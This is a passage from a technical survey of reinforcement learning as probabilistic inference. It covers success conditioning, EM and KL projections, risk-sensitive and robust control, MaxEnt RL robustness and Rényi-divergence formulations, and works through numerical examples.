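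Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, makes the same distinction between good actions, which an imitator can copy, and "lucky draws" from the environment, which it cannot. Yet Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment, provided that success is a real yes-or-no outcome and is what the designer wants. When such conditioning fails, it does so by changing the policy too little. For example, if two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round of conditioning on a uniform policy raises the success rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

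The lottery is consistent with this theorem, even though conditioning on success lowers the expected reward from 1.05 to 0.16. Success in the lottery means the imagined signal $O$, whose probability is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. Conditioning raises the probability of that signal, and the policy's risk-sensitive value rises from 4.74 to 5.37. The expected reward falls because the chosen signal gives so much weight to rare high returns.

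Suppose instead that each outcome counts as a success with probability equal to one tenth of its reward. The safe action then succeeds 20% of the time and the ticket 1% of the time, so conditioning on success picks the ticket with probability $0.01/0.21 = 0.048$. Choosing actions with these new probabilities raises the expected reward from 1.05 to 1.91. The posterior still overstates the ticket's chance of winning, because only winning tickets can succeed, but the action probabilities now depend on the ticket's average reward.

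## Repeated updates: where each view ends up

Conditioning on success and KL-regularised control each turn a reference policy into a new policy. If the new policy becomes the reference for the next round, the penalty applies only to the latest change, so the policy can gradually move far from the original reference. Over many rounds, KL-regularised updates approach the highest expected return, while conditioning approaches the highest risk-sensitive value.

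### Expectation–maximisation for control

The EM algorithm applies to control if we treat the policy as the unknown parameter. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in round $k$. The E-step reweights the trajectories of $\pi_k$ by $e^{\beta R}$ to get the exact posterior $q_k$. The M-step then finds the policy under which trajectories drawn from $q_k$ are most probable. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, so this means maximising

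$$\mathbb{E}_{q_k}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

If the agent can use any policy, the maximum is at the posterior's action probabilities, $\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = q_k(a \mid s)$, so each round of EM conditions the current policy on success once.

In the earlier choice between rewards of 0 and 1 with $\beta = 2$, each round multiplies the odds of the good action by $e^2 = 7.39$. Over three rounds, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.451, 0.858 and 0.978. The policy's risk-sensitive value rises from 0.247 to 0.678, 0.935 and 0.990, and approaches 1 with further rounds. This value cannot fall, because EM never lowers the marginal likelihood.

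When the policy is a neural network, the M-step usually has no closed form. Abdulsamad and colleagues instead take small steps up the gradient of the log marginal likelihood. This gradient equals the average of $\nabla\log p_\pi(\tau)$ over the exact posterior. They sample from that posterior with a particle filter, which simulates many trajectories and repeatedly replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones. Their method needs a full model of the environment.

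### I-projections and M-projections

Maximising the M-step's objective is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_k,p_\pi)$, the divergence of the posterior from the policy's trajectories. Statisticians call the result an M-projection (moment projection). Minimising the divergence with its arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,q_k)$, gives an I-projection (information projection). The I-projection is the solution of KL-regularised control, by the identity behind equation 16.

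Neumann (2011) calls policies from the M-projection "reward-attracted" and those from the I-projection "cost-averse" in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*. The M-projection averages over runs from the posterior, where bad outcomes are rare, so it mainly penalises a policy for missing successful runs. The I-projection averages over the policy's own runs and heavily penalises any that are improbable under the posterior. If a losing ticket in the earlier lottery gave a reward of −1,000, the M-projection policy would still nearly always buy the ticket, while the I-projection policy almost never would.

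The direction also matters in a deterministic environment if the policy cannot match the posterior. Suppose the posterior over a continuous action has two equal Gaussian peaks, at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and the policy must be a single Gaussian. The M-projection matches the posterior's mean of 0 and variance of 26. About 44% of the policy's actions then fall between −3 and 3, where the posterior puts only 2% of its probability. The I-projection covers only one of the peaks.

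Neumann tested both projections on a simulated cannon that had to hit targets at different distances in varying wind. Several combinations of angle and speed could hit the same target, so averaging over the successful shots could produce a miss. The I-projection learned faster and found better policies. However, it generally needs numerical optimisation. It may also settle on an inferior peak, although Neumann did not observe this in the tests.

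Many papers call the two directions forward and reverse KL, but they don't all use the names the same way. Bhole and colleagues call $\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,q_k)$ forward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) follows the more common usage in machine learning, where the forward divergence has the target distribution as its first argument. Minimising that divergence is the same as maximum likelihood on data drawn from the target.

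Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a generative model that must learn a new behaviour while keeping an old one for, say, 30% of its outputs. They represent each behaviour as a Gaussian. Minimising the forward divergence on data from the new behaviour alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. Minimising the reverse divergence from the full mixture keeps it at 30%.

However, this comparison changes the target as well as the direction. Under the paper's formulas for behaviours that do not overlap, both divergences are smallest at 30% when the full mixture is the target. The old behaviour disappears because the training data leave it out, and adding old examples restores it in proportion to their share of the data.

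### Two procedures, two limits

The lottery offers a choice between a safe 2 and a ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.01. At $\beta = 1$, conditioning multiplies the odds of buying the ticket by $221.3/e^2 \approx 29.9$ each round. A KL-regularised update multiplies them by $e^{0.1-2} \approx 0.15$. Starting from even odds, the two procedures move in opposite directions:

| Updates so far | Method | Probability of buying the ticket | Expected reward | Risk-sensitive value |
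|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| 1 | Conditioning | 0.968 | 0.16 | 5.37 |
| 2 | Conditioning | 0.9989 | 0.10 | 5.40 |
| 3 | Conditioning | 0.99996 | 0.10 | 5.40 |
| 1 | KL-regularised | 0.130 | 1.75 | 3.56 |
| 2 | KL-regularised | 0.022 | 1.96 | 2.49 |
| 3 | KL-regularised | 0.003 | 1.99 | 2.09 |

Each procedure raises its own objective every round and, in this problem, lowers the other procedure's objective. In the choice between two certain rewards, both procedures would multiply the odds by the same factor and give the same policies.

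Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, identified both limits. They proved that repeated I-projections reach the best expected return if the starting policy gives every action a positive probability, and showed that repeated conditioning converges to the risk-seeking optimum. They stated the second result ten years before Tom Lefebvre, whom Bhole and colleagues credit with it. Lefebvre (2022), in *Probabilistic Control and Majorization of Optimal Control*, added an explanation that covers both limits and showed that the M-projection coincides with maximum likelihood estimation.

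#### The majorisation argument

Lefebvre's explanation, which Bhole and colleagues give in a short form, relies on a substitute objective that is easier to optimise than the real one. For expected return, the substitute in round $k$ is

$$G(\pi \mid \pi_k) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,p_{\pi_k}).$$

This never exceeds the expected return of $\pi$, and the two are equal when $\pi = \pi_k$. If $\pi_{k+1}$ maximises the substitute, then

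$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[R] \;\ge\; G(\pi_{k+1} \mid \pi_k) \;\ge\; G(\pi_k \mid \pi_k) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[R].$$

In the first KL-regularised update of the lottery, these quantities are 1.75, 1.45, 1.05 and 1.05. The name "majorisation" comes from the version for costs, in which the controller minimises a substitute that lies above the objective.

For risk-seeking control, the argument starts from the Gibbs formula for chance events. With $\kappa$ as the imagined transition probabilities of the two-weight problem,

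$$V_\beta(\pi) = \max_\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\kappa}\Big[R - \frac1\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\kappa(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

The substitute $G_\beta(\pi \mid \pi_k)$ also subtracts a penalty for changing the policy. It is the two-weight objective with $\pi_k$ as the reference and both weights equal to $\beta$.

For any $\kappa$, the average extra penalty is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi_k$. The same chain of inequalities therefore holds with $V_\beta$ in place of the expected return. The policy that maximises $G_\beta$ has the exact posterior's action probabilities, so no round of conditioning lowers the risk-sensitive value.

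The two procedures are also two versions of EM. Both maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(q,p_\pi)$ by alternating between a trajectory distribution $q$ and a policy $\pi$. If $q$ can be any distribution, the best $q$ is the exact posterior, and the objective becomes $V_\beta(\pi)$. Rawlik and colleagues describe their I-projection method as EM with $q$ limited to distributions that some policy can produce in the real environment. The best $\pi$ is then the policy that produces $q$, which makes the penalty zero and leaves only the expected return.

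An agent can improve its policy without fully maximising the substitute. Any policy $\pi$ with $G(\pi \mid \pi_k) > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[R]$ has a higher expected return than $\pi_k$. Rawlik and colleagues use this to update only some time steps in each round. But improving in each round does not guarantee that the agent reaches the optimum, and an agent with a restricted set of policies may stop at a worse policy.

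#### What β controls

For KL-regularised updates, $\beta$ affects the speed but not the destination. Let $V_k$ be the KL-regularised value function computed in round $k$. The update is

$$\log\pi_k(a \mid s) = \log\pi_{k-1}(a \mid s) + \beta\Big(r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s') - V_k(s)\Big),$$

where the value functions also depend on the time step. Adding $N$ of these equations gives

$$\log\pi_N(a \mid s) = \log\rho(a \mid s) + N\beta\Big(r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V(s') - \bar V(s)\Big),$$

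where $\rho$ is the original reference and $\bar V$ is the average of the $N$ value functions. This is the solution of a single KL-regularised problem with $N\beta$ in place of $\beta$. Repeating the update therefore weakens the total penalty for leaving the original reference.

The policy $\pi_N$ maximises the expected return minus $\frac{1}{N\beta}$ times the divergence from $\rho$. Its expected return is therefore below that of any other policy $\hat\pi$ by at most

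$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\hat\pi},p_\rho)}{N\beta}.$$

Rawlik and colleagues prove the same bound for the average over the $N$ rounds. In Cliffworld, the best route has a divergence of 18.0 nats from the random walk. At $\beta = 1$, the policy's return after 20 updates is therefore within about 0.9 of the best return, 88. The bound assumes exact updates, which require a known environment.

For conditioning, $\beta$ can change the destination too. In a one-step problem, $N$ rounds give

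$$\pi_N(a) \propto \rho(a)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid a]\big)^N.$$

This is the solution of the two-weight problem with $\beta_\pi = N\beta$ and $\beta_p = \beta$. The policy gets closer to deterministic with each round, but its risk sensitivity stays the same. Bhole and colleagues therefore observe that the speed of convergence need not be tied to the risk parameter.

In the lottery, repeated conditioning ends with the agent always buying the ticket if $\beta$ is above about 0.52, and always taking the safe action if it is below. At $\beta = 0.5$, each round multiplies the ticket's odds by 0.91, so the ticket's probability is still 0.009 after 50 rounds. Rawlik and colleagues note that conditioning with a small $\beta$ can give nearly risk-neutral policies for any control problem. However, a smaller $\beta$ makes progress slower, because each round changes the policy less.

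### Likelihoods proportional to reward

Maximum likelihood is risk-seeking here because the probability of success is exponential in the return. Two earlier uses of EM in reinforcement learning made this probability proportional to reward instead. In 1997, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton analysed a learning rule for problems with an immediate reward. The rule increases an action's probability in proportion to the reward it earns. They showed that the rule is a form of EM and that, under certain conditions, it always increases the average reward.

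Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to problems with many steps. The difficulty is that a return is a sum of rewards, whereas the probability of several independent successes is a product. They solve this by letting only one randomly chosen step count. The model draws a stopping time $T$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, and the run succeeds with a probability equal to the reward at step $T$, after rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Averaging over the stopping time gives

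$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t],$$

which is the expected discounted return times a constant. Maximising this likelihood is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning, even in a random environment.

The E-step computes the posterior over states, actions and stopping times. The standard M-step multiplies each action's probability by its expected discounted return $Q^\pi(s,a)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Toussaint and Storkey use a faster version that immediately picks the action with the highest $Q^\pi$. With exact inference, this faster version is standard policy iteration.

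Toussaint and Storkey tested the method on a maze with 100 × 100 cells, where 20% of moves had random results. It found the same policy as policy iteration and value iteration in the states the agent was likely to visit. It also needed far less computation, mainly because it was given the start state and could skip irrelevant parts of the maze. They acknowledge that the older methods could use similar shortcuts.

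In the earlier version of the lottery, where the probability of success is one tenth of the reward, each round of EM multiplies the ticket's odds by 0.05, so its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.048 and then to 0.0025.

A proportional likelihood can handle negative rewards only if we add a constant to every reward, and the constant affects the speed of learning. Adding 10 to every payment in the lottery changes the factor from 0.05 to $10.1/12 = 0.84$, although the agent still ends with the safe action. With an exponential likelihood, adding a constant has no effect, but the result depends on the unit of reward. Halving every payment would make repeated conditioning at $\beta = 1$ end with the safe action instead of the ticket.

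### Policy search algorithms

Robotics researchers derived a similar exponential update by limiting how far each step can move the policy. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, argued that policy improvement often loses information from earlier experience, causing premature convergence and implausible solutions. Their algorithm maximises expected reward while capping each update's KL divergence from the data collected so far. The penalty weight $1/\beta$ becomes the Lagrange multiplier of this cap, so $\beta$ can change from round to round.

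In the lottery, a cap of 0.307 nats would make $\beta$ equal to 1 in the first update. After that update, always choosing the safe action is 0.139 nats away, which is within the cap, so the agent could reach the best policy in the second update. An agent that had to estimate the rewards from a few tickets would have more reason to move slowly.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) introduced an algorithm, MPO, that separates the improved action probabilities from the neural network that has to represent them. Its E-step keeps the real transition probabilities and reweights the current policy's actions:

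$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

The M-step trains the network to reproduce $q$, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as projecting $q$ back onto the policies that the network can represent. A prior over the network's parameters discourages large changes. *V-MPO* (2019) adapted the same two steps to learning from runs of the current policy.

The M-step of MPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)$ in each state, the same direction as an M-projection, but this does not make it risk-seeking. The values $Q(s,a)$ are expected returns under the real transition probabilities, so $q$ gives no extra weight to lucky outcomes. In the lottery, $q$ would assign probability 0.130 to buying the ticket, and so would a network that matched $q$ exactly. An M-projection leads to risk-seeking when its target is the exact posterior, whose action probabilities are based on changed transition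 probabilities.

The direction can still cause the averaging that Neumann described if the network outputs a single Gaussian. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the two steps to robot policies that can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. These policies generate short sequences of movements by gradually transforming random noise, so it is impractical to compute the probability of a given sequence, which earlier methods based on inference needed.

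Chen and colleagues avoid it by sampling candidate sequences from the current policy and weighting each by the exponential of its estimated value. They then train the policy to imitate the weighted samples, limiting the size of each update. On four real-world manipulation tasks, the method reached a 96.7% success rate within 50,000 steps of online training. The robots had first learned from human demonstrations, so the success rate reflects this pre-training as well as the updates.

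## Risk aversion, adversaries and Rényi divergence

The convergence results for repeated updates assumed a positive $\beta$. A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse and turns the maximum in the Gibbs formula into a minimum:

$$V_\beta(R) = \frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = \min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[R] + \frac{1}{|\beta|}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)\Big\}.$$

An imagined adversary now chooses $q$ to minimise the expected return under $q$ plus a penalty of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)/|\beta|$, where $p$ is the real distribution. Its best choice is $p$ reweighted by $e^{-|\beta|R}$. For the coin that pays 0 or 10, at $\beta = -0.5$, the adversary cuts the probability of the 10 from 0.5 to 0.0067. The expected payment falls to 0.067, and adding the penalty of 1.306 gives the coin's certainty equivalent of 1.37.

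The parallel with likelihood survives if we imagine a signal of failure, $F$, in place of the signal of success. Let its probability be $c\,e^{-|\beta|R(\tau)}$. Then

$$\log P(F=1) = \log c - |\beta|\,V_\beta,$$

so a risk-averse agent chooses its policy to minimise the marginal likelihood of a bad event.

Approximation is riskier here than with positive $\beta$. The ELBO is still a lower bound on $\log P(F=1)$, but the minus sign makes it an upper bound on the agent's value, so an imperfect $q$ overstates how good a policy is. If the adversary in the coin example could cut the chance of the 10 only to 0.2, the coin would seem to be worth 2.39. The EM argument also fails, because it relies on both steps raising the same objective, whereas here the agent raises it and the adversary lowers it.

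### Robust control

Engineers have a practical use for the adversary, because their models are never exactly right. Let $p$ be the distribution of trajectories under the design model and $q$ the distribution in the real system. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, start from an inequality that follows directly from the minimum above. For rewards and negative $\beta$, it is

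$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \ge V_\beta(p) - \frac{1}{|\beta|}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p).$$

The left side is an ordinary expected return in the real system, and the right side depends only on the design model and a bound on its error.

Suppose the coin's real chance of paying 10 is 0.4 and the design model says it is 0.5. The divergence is 0.020. The inequality guarantees an average of at least 1.33 at $\beta = -0.5$ and 3.60 at $\beta = -0.1$, and at $\beta = -0.041$ it gives the true average of 4. An engineer who knows the divergence is at most $d$ can choose $\beta$ to maximise the guarantee, $V_\beta(p) - d/|\beta|$.

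Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, describe uncertainty with a limit of this kind on the KL divergence between the assumed and real noise. Their 1997 conference paper of the same title had already solved both the worst-case analysis and the design of a controller that uses only a measured output.

The same mathematics appears in economics. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) link robust control to max–min expected utility, a theory in which a person judges each option by its worst expected utility over a set of probability distributions. They interpret the perturbed models of robust control as that set. On this reading, $\beta$ measures distrust of a model rather than dislike of gambles, although both can lead to the same choices.

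The inequality gives no useful bound when the divergence is infinite. In continuous time, this happens whenever the real noise differs in strength from the assumed noise. Dupuis and colleagues point out that the guarantee therefore covers only errors in the drift, even though noise strength is often hard to estimate. They suggest replacing the design model with a more general random process.

They also prove a stability theorem for drift errors. If the design model has drift $-x$, noise of variance 1 per unit of time and a reward of $-\tfrac12x^2$ per unit of time, the long-run risk-averse value is finite for $\beta$ between −1 and 0. The theorem then implies that the real system's long-run mean square displacement is finite if the drift error is at most $k|x|$ with $k^2 < |\beta|$. At $\beta = -0.25$, the error can be up to half the drift. As $\beta$ approaches −1, the theorem allows almost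 any error that leaves some pull towards zero.

The adversary can also be a real opponent. Patil computes the best control under a worst-case attack by simulating random trajectories from the current state. When the attacker incurs a KL penalty, control theorists call the game minimax KL control.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

KL-regularised control with positive $\beta$ has an adversary too, but this one changes rewards instead of odds. The second version of the Gibbs formula, which maximises over functions, expresses the KL penalty as a maximum. Substituting it into the objective for a single choice gives

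$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \min_\Delta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta] + \frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[e^{\beta\Delta}\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary lowers the reward of each action $a$ by $\Delta(a)$, which may be negative. The last term stops the adversary from lowering every reward. The minimum is the same if we replace that term with the constraint $\mathbb{E}_\rho[e^{\beta\Delta}] \le 1$. The worst-case reduction is $\Delta = \frac1\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$.

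*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows that regularised policies maximise return against a worst-case reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the worst-case rewards for KL and related penalties in multi-step problems.

Suppose two actions have rewards 2 and 1, the reference is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy takes the better action with probability 0.731. Its expected reward is 1.731, and subtracting the penalty of 0.111 leaves 1.620. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620, so both become 1.620 and the agent has no reason to change its policy. Brekelmans and colleagues use this indifference to check that a policy is optimal. The policy earns at least 1.620 on average under any change that satisfies the constraint, which rules out lowering both rewards.

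#### What Eysenbach and Levine prove

Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning adds the entropy of the policy to the reward. With finitely many actions, this entropy is a constant minus the policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so MaxEnt RL is KL-regularised control with a uniform reference. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves two theorems about MaxEnt RL. The first concerns changes to the reward, and the example with rewards 2 and 1 comes from that paper.

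The entropy bonus adds a constant to the optimal value, which in the example becomes $1.620 + \log 2 = 2.313$. This exceeds the reward of either action, so a guarantee of 2.313 cannot cover the original rewards. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, this is why plots in Eysenbach and Levine's paper suggest that MaxEnt learning is not robust to its own training reward, and that a larger entropy bonus may reduce robustness. Using the divergence from a normalised reference reverses both conclusions.

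The second theorem concerns changes to the transition probabilities. It requires positive rewards and transitions with finite entropy. The agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r = \frac1T\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the next state. Let $J(\pi; p, r)$ be the expected return plus the policy's entropy. Then

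$$\min_{\tilde p}\,J(\pi;\tilde p,r) \ge T\,e^{J(\pi;p,\bar r)},$$

where $\tilde p$ ranges over transition probabilities that are close enough to $p$ by a measure specific to the theorem. The allowed distance is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so more random policies are robust to larger changes.

Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic reward depends on the entropy of the transitions, which is hard to estimate unless it is the same everywhere. They also note that their measure of closeness differs from the standard ones in robust control, and that MaxEnt learning may not be robust by those measures. Finally, they note that training on the ordinary reward gives a robustness guarantee for a different reward, which may not be the one the designer cares about.

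In the experiments, a robot learned to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst displacement of the hole. For small displacements, standard and MaxEnt policies both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the MaxEnt policy succeeded, and beyond that both failed. In a pushing task, a disturbance moved the puck after 20 steps, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the larger disturbances. The MaxEnt policies had learned several routes to the goal, so an obstacle on one route left others open. This is a plausible source of robustness, though it does not depend on the pessimistic reward in the theorem.

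### Risk-sensitive path integrals

Kappen's agent is risk-neutral, but the same method can handle any attitude to risk. *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen, 2012) gives the agent a separate risk parameter $\beta$. For noise variance $\sigma^2$ and effort cost $\tfrac12cu^2$, the noise condition fixes the value $\beta_0 = 1/(c\sigma^2)$.

Risk sensitivity adds $\tfrac12\beta\sigma^2(V')^2$ to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Choosing the best control already contributes $(V')^2/2c$, which equals $\tfrac12\beta_0\sigma^2(V')^2$. The two terms combine:

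$$-\partial_tV = r + bV' + \tfrac12\sigma^2V'' + \tfrac12(\beta_0+\beta)\,\sigma^2(V')^2.$$

Setting $V = \frac{1}{\beta_0+\beta}\log\psi$ makes this linear, as before, and the solution is

$$V(x,t) = \frac{1}{\beta_0+\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{u=0}\big[e^{(\beta_0+\beta)R} \,\big|\, x_t = x\big].$$

The ability to control the system therefore has the same effect on the value as adding $\beta_0$ to the risk parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the result is Kappen's formula. At $\beta = -\beta_0$ the two effects cancel, and the optimal value is the plain expected return of the uncontrolled system. The agent still acts, because the optimal control is $V'/c$ in every case. The assumptions are the same as Kappen's, with the added requirement that the average be finite.

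With $c = \sigma^2 = 1$, a final reward of $-\tfrac12x^2$ and one unit of time left, the optimal control is $-x/(2+\beta)$. A risk-neutral agent ($\beta = 0$) pushes towards zero at speed $x/2$, and a risk-seeking agent with $\beta = 1$ pushes at $x/3$. Risk-averse agents push harder, at $x$ when $\beta = -1$ and $2x$ when $\beta = -1.5$. At $\beta = -2$ the average becomes infinite, which is Whittle's breakdown again.

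With bounded rewards there is no breakdown, but extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both lead to inaction, because effort seems wasted. An extremely optimistic agent expects the noise to produce the best outcome without help, while an extremely pessimistic one expects the worst outcome whatever it does.

In Kappen's problem with two narrow slits, the agent waits in the middle before choosing one. If the targets are attractive enough, risk sensitivity multiplies the control by $\beta_0/(\beta_0+\beta)$ but does not change the time at which the agent should choose. With two threats the pattern is reversed, so the agent steers outwards early on to escape both, but later an agent in the middle stays there because passing either threat has become too dangerous.

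van den Broek and colleagues also simulated a target next to a threat. Ending between −0.1 and 0 earned 10, ending between 0 and 0.1 cost 10, and the agent started on the boundary with one unit of time left. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of $\beta = 1$, 0, −1 and −3. More risk-averse agents had fewer runs with very high total costs, but their most common cost was higher.

### A Rényi penalty in discrete time

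In discrete time, adding exponential utility to Todorov's problem while keeping the KL penalty would make the Bellman equation non-linear. Dvijotham and Todorov restore linearity by changing the penalty to a Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(q,p) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_xq(x)^\alpha\,p(x)^{1-\alpha},$$

which tends to the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For a fair coin $q$ and a coin $p$ that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.223 at order ½, 0.511 at order 1 and 1.022 at order 2. Higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much more probable under $q$ than under $p$.

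Let $1/\beta_0$ be the KL weight in the risk-neutral problem. Translated into rewards, Dvijotham and Todorov's central result extends the Gibbs formula:

$$\max_q\Big\{\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\beta f}\big] - \frac{1}{\beta_0+\beta}\,D_{1+\beta/\beta_0}(q,p)\Big\} = \frac{1}{\beta_0+\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{(\beta_0+\beta)f}\big].$$

The maximum is at $q \propto p\,e^{\beta_0f}$. With the passive dynamics as $p$ and the next state's value as $f$, this makes the Bellman equation linear in $z = e^{(\beta_0+\beta)V}$:

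$$z_t(s) = e^{(\beta_0+\beta)r(s)}\sum_{s'}\bar p(s' \mid s)\,z_{t+1}(s').$$

At $\beta = -\beta_0$ the equation is linear in $V$ itself. The theorem assumes, as Todorov's does, that the controller can choose the next state's distribution directly. The new penalty is partly justified because it equals the KL penalty when the two distributions are Gaussians with the same variance. Over short time steps, the problem therefore becomes the one van den Broek and colleagues solved.

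For negative $\beta$, Dvijotham and Todorov describe the problem as a game. The controller proposes a distribution for the next state, and an adversary changes it, incurring a KL penalty of weight $1/|\beta|$. Under optimal play, the system follows the passive dynamics reweighted by $e^{(\beta_0+\beta)V}$. At $\beta = -\beta_0$, the adversary exactly cancels the controller's changes to the dynamics. For $\beta < -\beta_0$, the system in the game moves towards worse states than it would under the passive dynamics.

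They tested the method on a point mass that had to stay near the top of either of two hills. One hill was 5% lower but broader, so a small disturbance was less likely to push the mass off it. On a grid of 101 × 101 states with $\beta_0 = 1$, the risk-averse controller ($\beta = -0.1$) kept the mass on the lower hill, and the risk-seeking controller ($\beta = 0.1$) kept it on the higher one. Under the risk-neutral controller, the mass spent almost equal time on each hill.

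### Rényi divergence from the exact posterior

A controller that chooses ordinary actions in a random environment cannot set the next state's distribution. Ito and Kashima cover this case by replacing the KL divergence in control as inference, so the Rényi divergence now measures the distance from the exact posterior. Choose the unit of reward so that the KL weight is 1. For $\beta$ below 1 and not zero,

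$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\exp\Big(\beta R + \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big)\Big] = \log\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[e^R\big] - D_{1-\beta}(p_\pi,q^*).$$

The left side is a risk-sensitive value in which the log-probability penalty is part of the return. The first term on the right does not depend on the new policy, so maximising this value is equivalent to minimising the divergence. Ito and Kashima prove the result for a uniform reference over a bounded set of actions.

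This objective connects the two sides of the parallel. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it becomes the KL-regularised value, or ELBO. As $\beta$ approaches 1, it becomes the log marginal likelihood for any policy that can take every action the reference allows. This limit is the same for all such policies, which leaves nothing to optimise, so the theorem stops at $\beta = 1$.

In their next theorem, the optimal policy is proportional to $\rho(a \mid s)\,e^{Q_t(s,a)}$. The values $Q_t$ come from the earlier recursion with separate weights, here 1 for actions and $\beta$ for chance events.

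Ito and Kashima also study a second version, in which the agent receives a bonus for the Rényi entropy of its policy in each state. The optimal policy is still proportional to $e^{Q}$, but the value becomes

$$V_t(s) = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\log\sum_ae^{(1+\beta)Q_t(s,a)}.$$

The factor $1+\beta$ is the one in Dvijotham and Todorov's equation. The two versions differ in whether the penalty varies with the action taken. In the earlier example, the uncontrolled system moves to a state worth 0 or −2 with equal probability. In all the optimal cases below, the controller moves it to the better state with probability 0.881.

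| β | Log-probability penalty, passive dynamics kept | Log-probability penalty, optimal control | Rényi penalty, optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.434 | −0.566 | −1.000 |
| −0.5 | −1.240 | −0.566 | −0.760 |
| 0 | −1.000 | −0.566 | −0.566 |
| 0.5 | −0.760 | −0.566 | −0.430 |

The log-probability penalty equalises the outcomes, as in Todorov's problem, so the optimal value is the same at every $\beta$. The Rényi penalty is the same whichever outcome occurs, so some risk remains and affects the value.

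Ito and Kashima trained a pendulum controller at several values of the risk parameter $\beta$, then lengthened the pendulum from 1.0 to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. The more risk-averse controllers lost less performance. The distribution of costs stayed nearly the same only for the controller with $\beta = -0.02$. Training failed when $|\beta|$ exceeded 0.03, because the exponentials became numerically unstable. The test used one selected policy for each $\beta$, so it is modest evidence of robustness.

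### Continuous time and the price of the match

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) extend the result to continuous time in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*. Minimax KL control allows only risk aversion, and they wanted one formulation for both risk aversion and risk seeking. Their target $q^*$ is the uncontrolled system's distribution over paths, reweighted by $e^{bR}$ for some $b > 0$, where $R$ excludes the cost of control. They minimise $D_\alpha(p_u,q^*)$ over controls $u$.

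The theorem has two assumptions. Control and noise must act on the system through the same channels, with no redundant controls. The control's energy must also be limited enough for Girsanov's theorem to apply. In one dimension, the problem is then equivalent to risk-sensitive control if

$$c = \frac{1}{(b-\beta)\,\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha = 1-\frac{\beta}{b}.$$

The equivalence includes a change of scale, because the best risk-sensitive control is $\alpha$ times the control that minimises the divergence.

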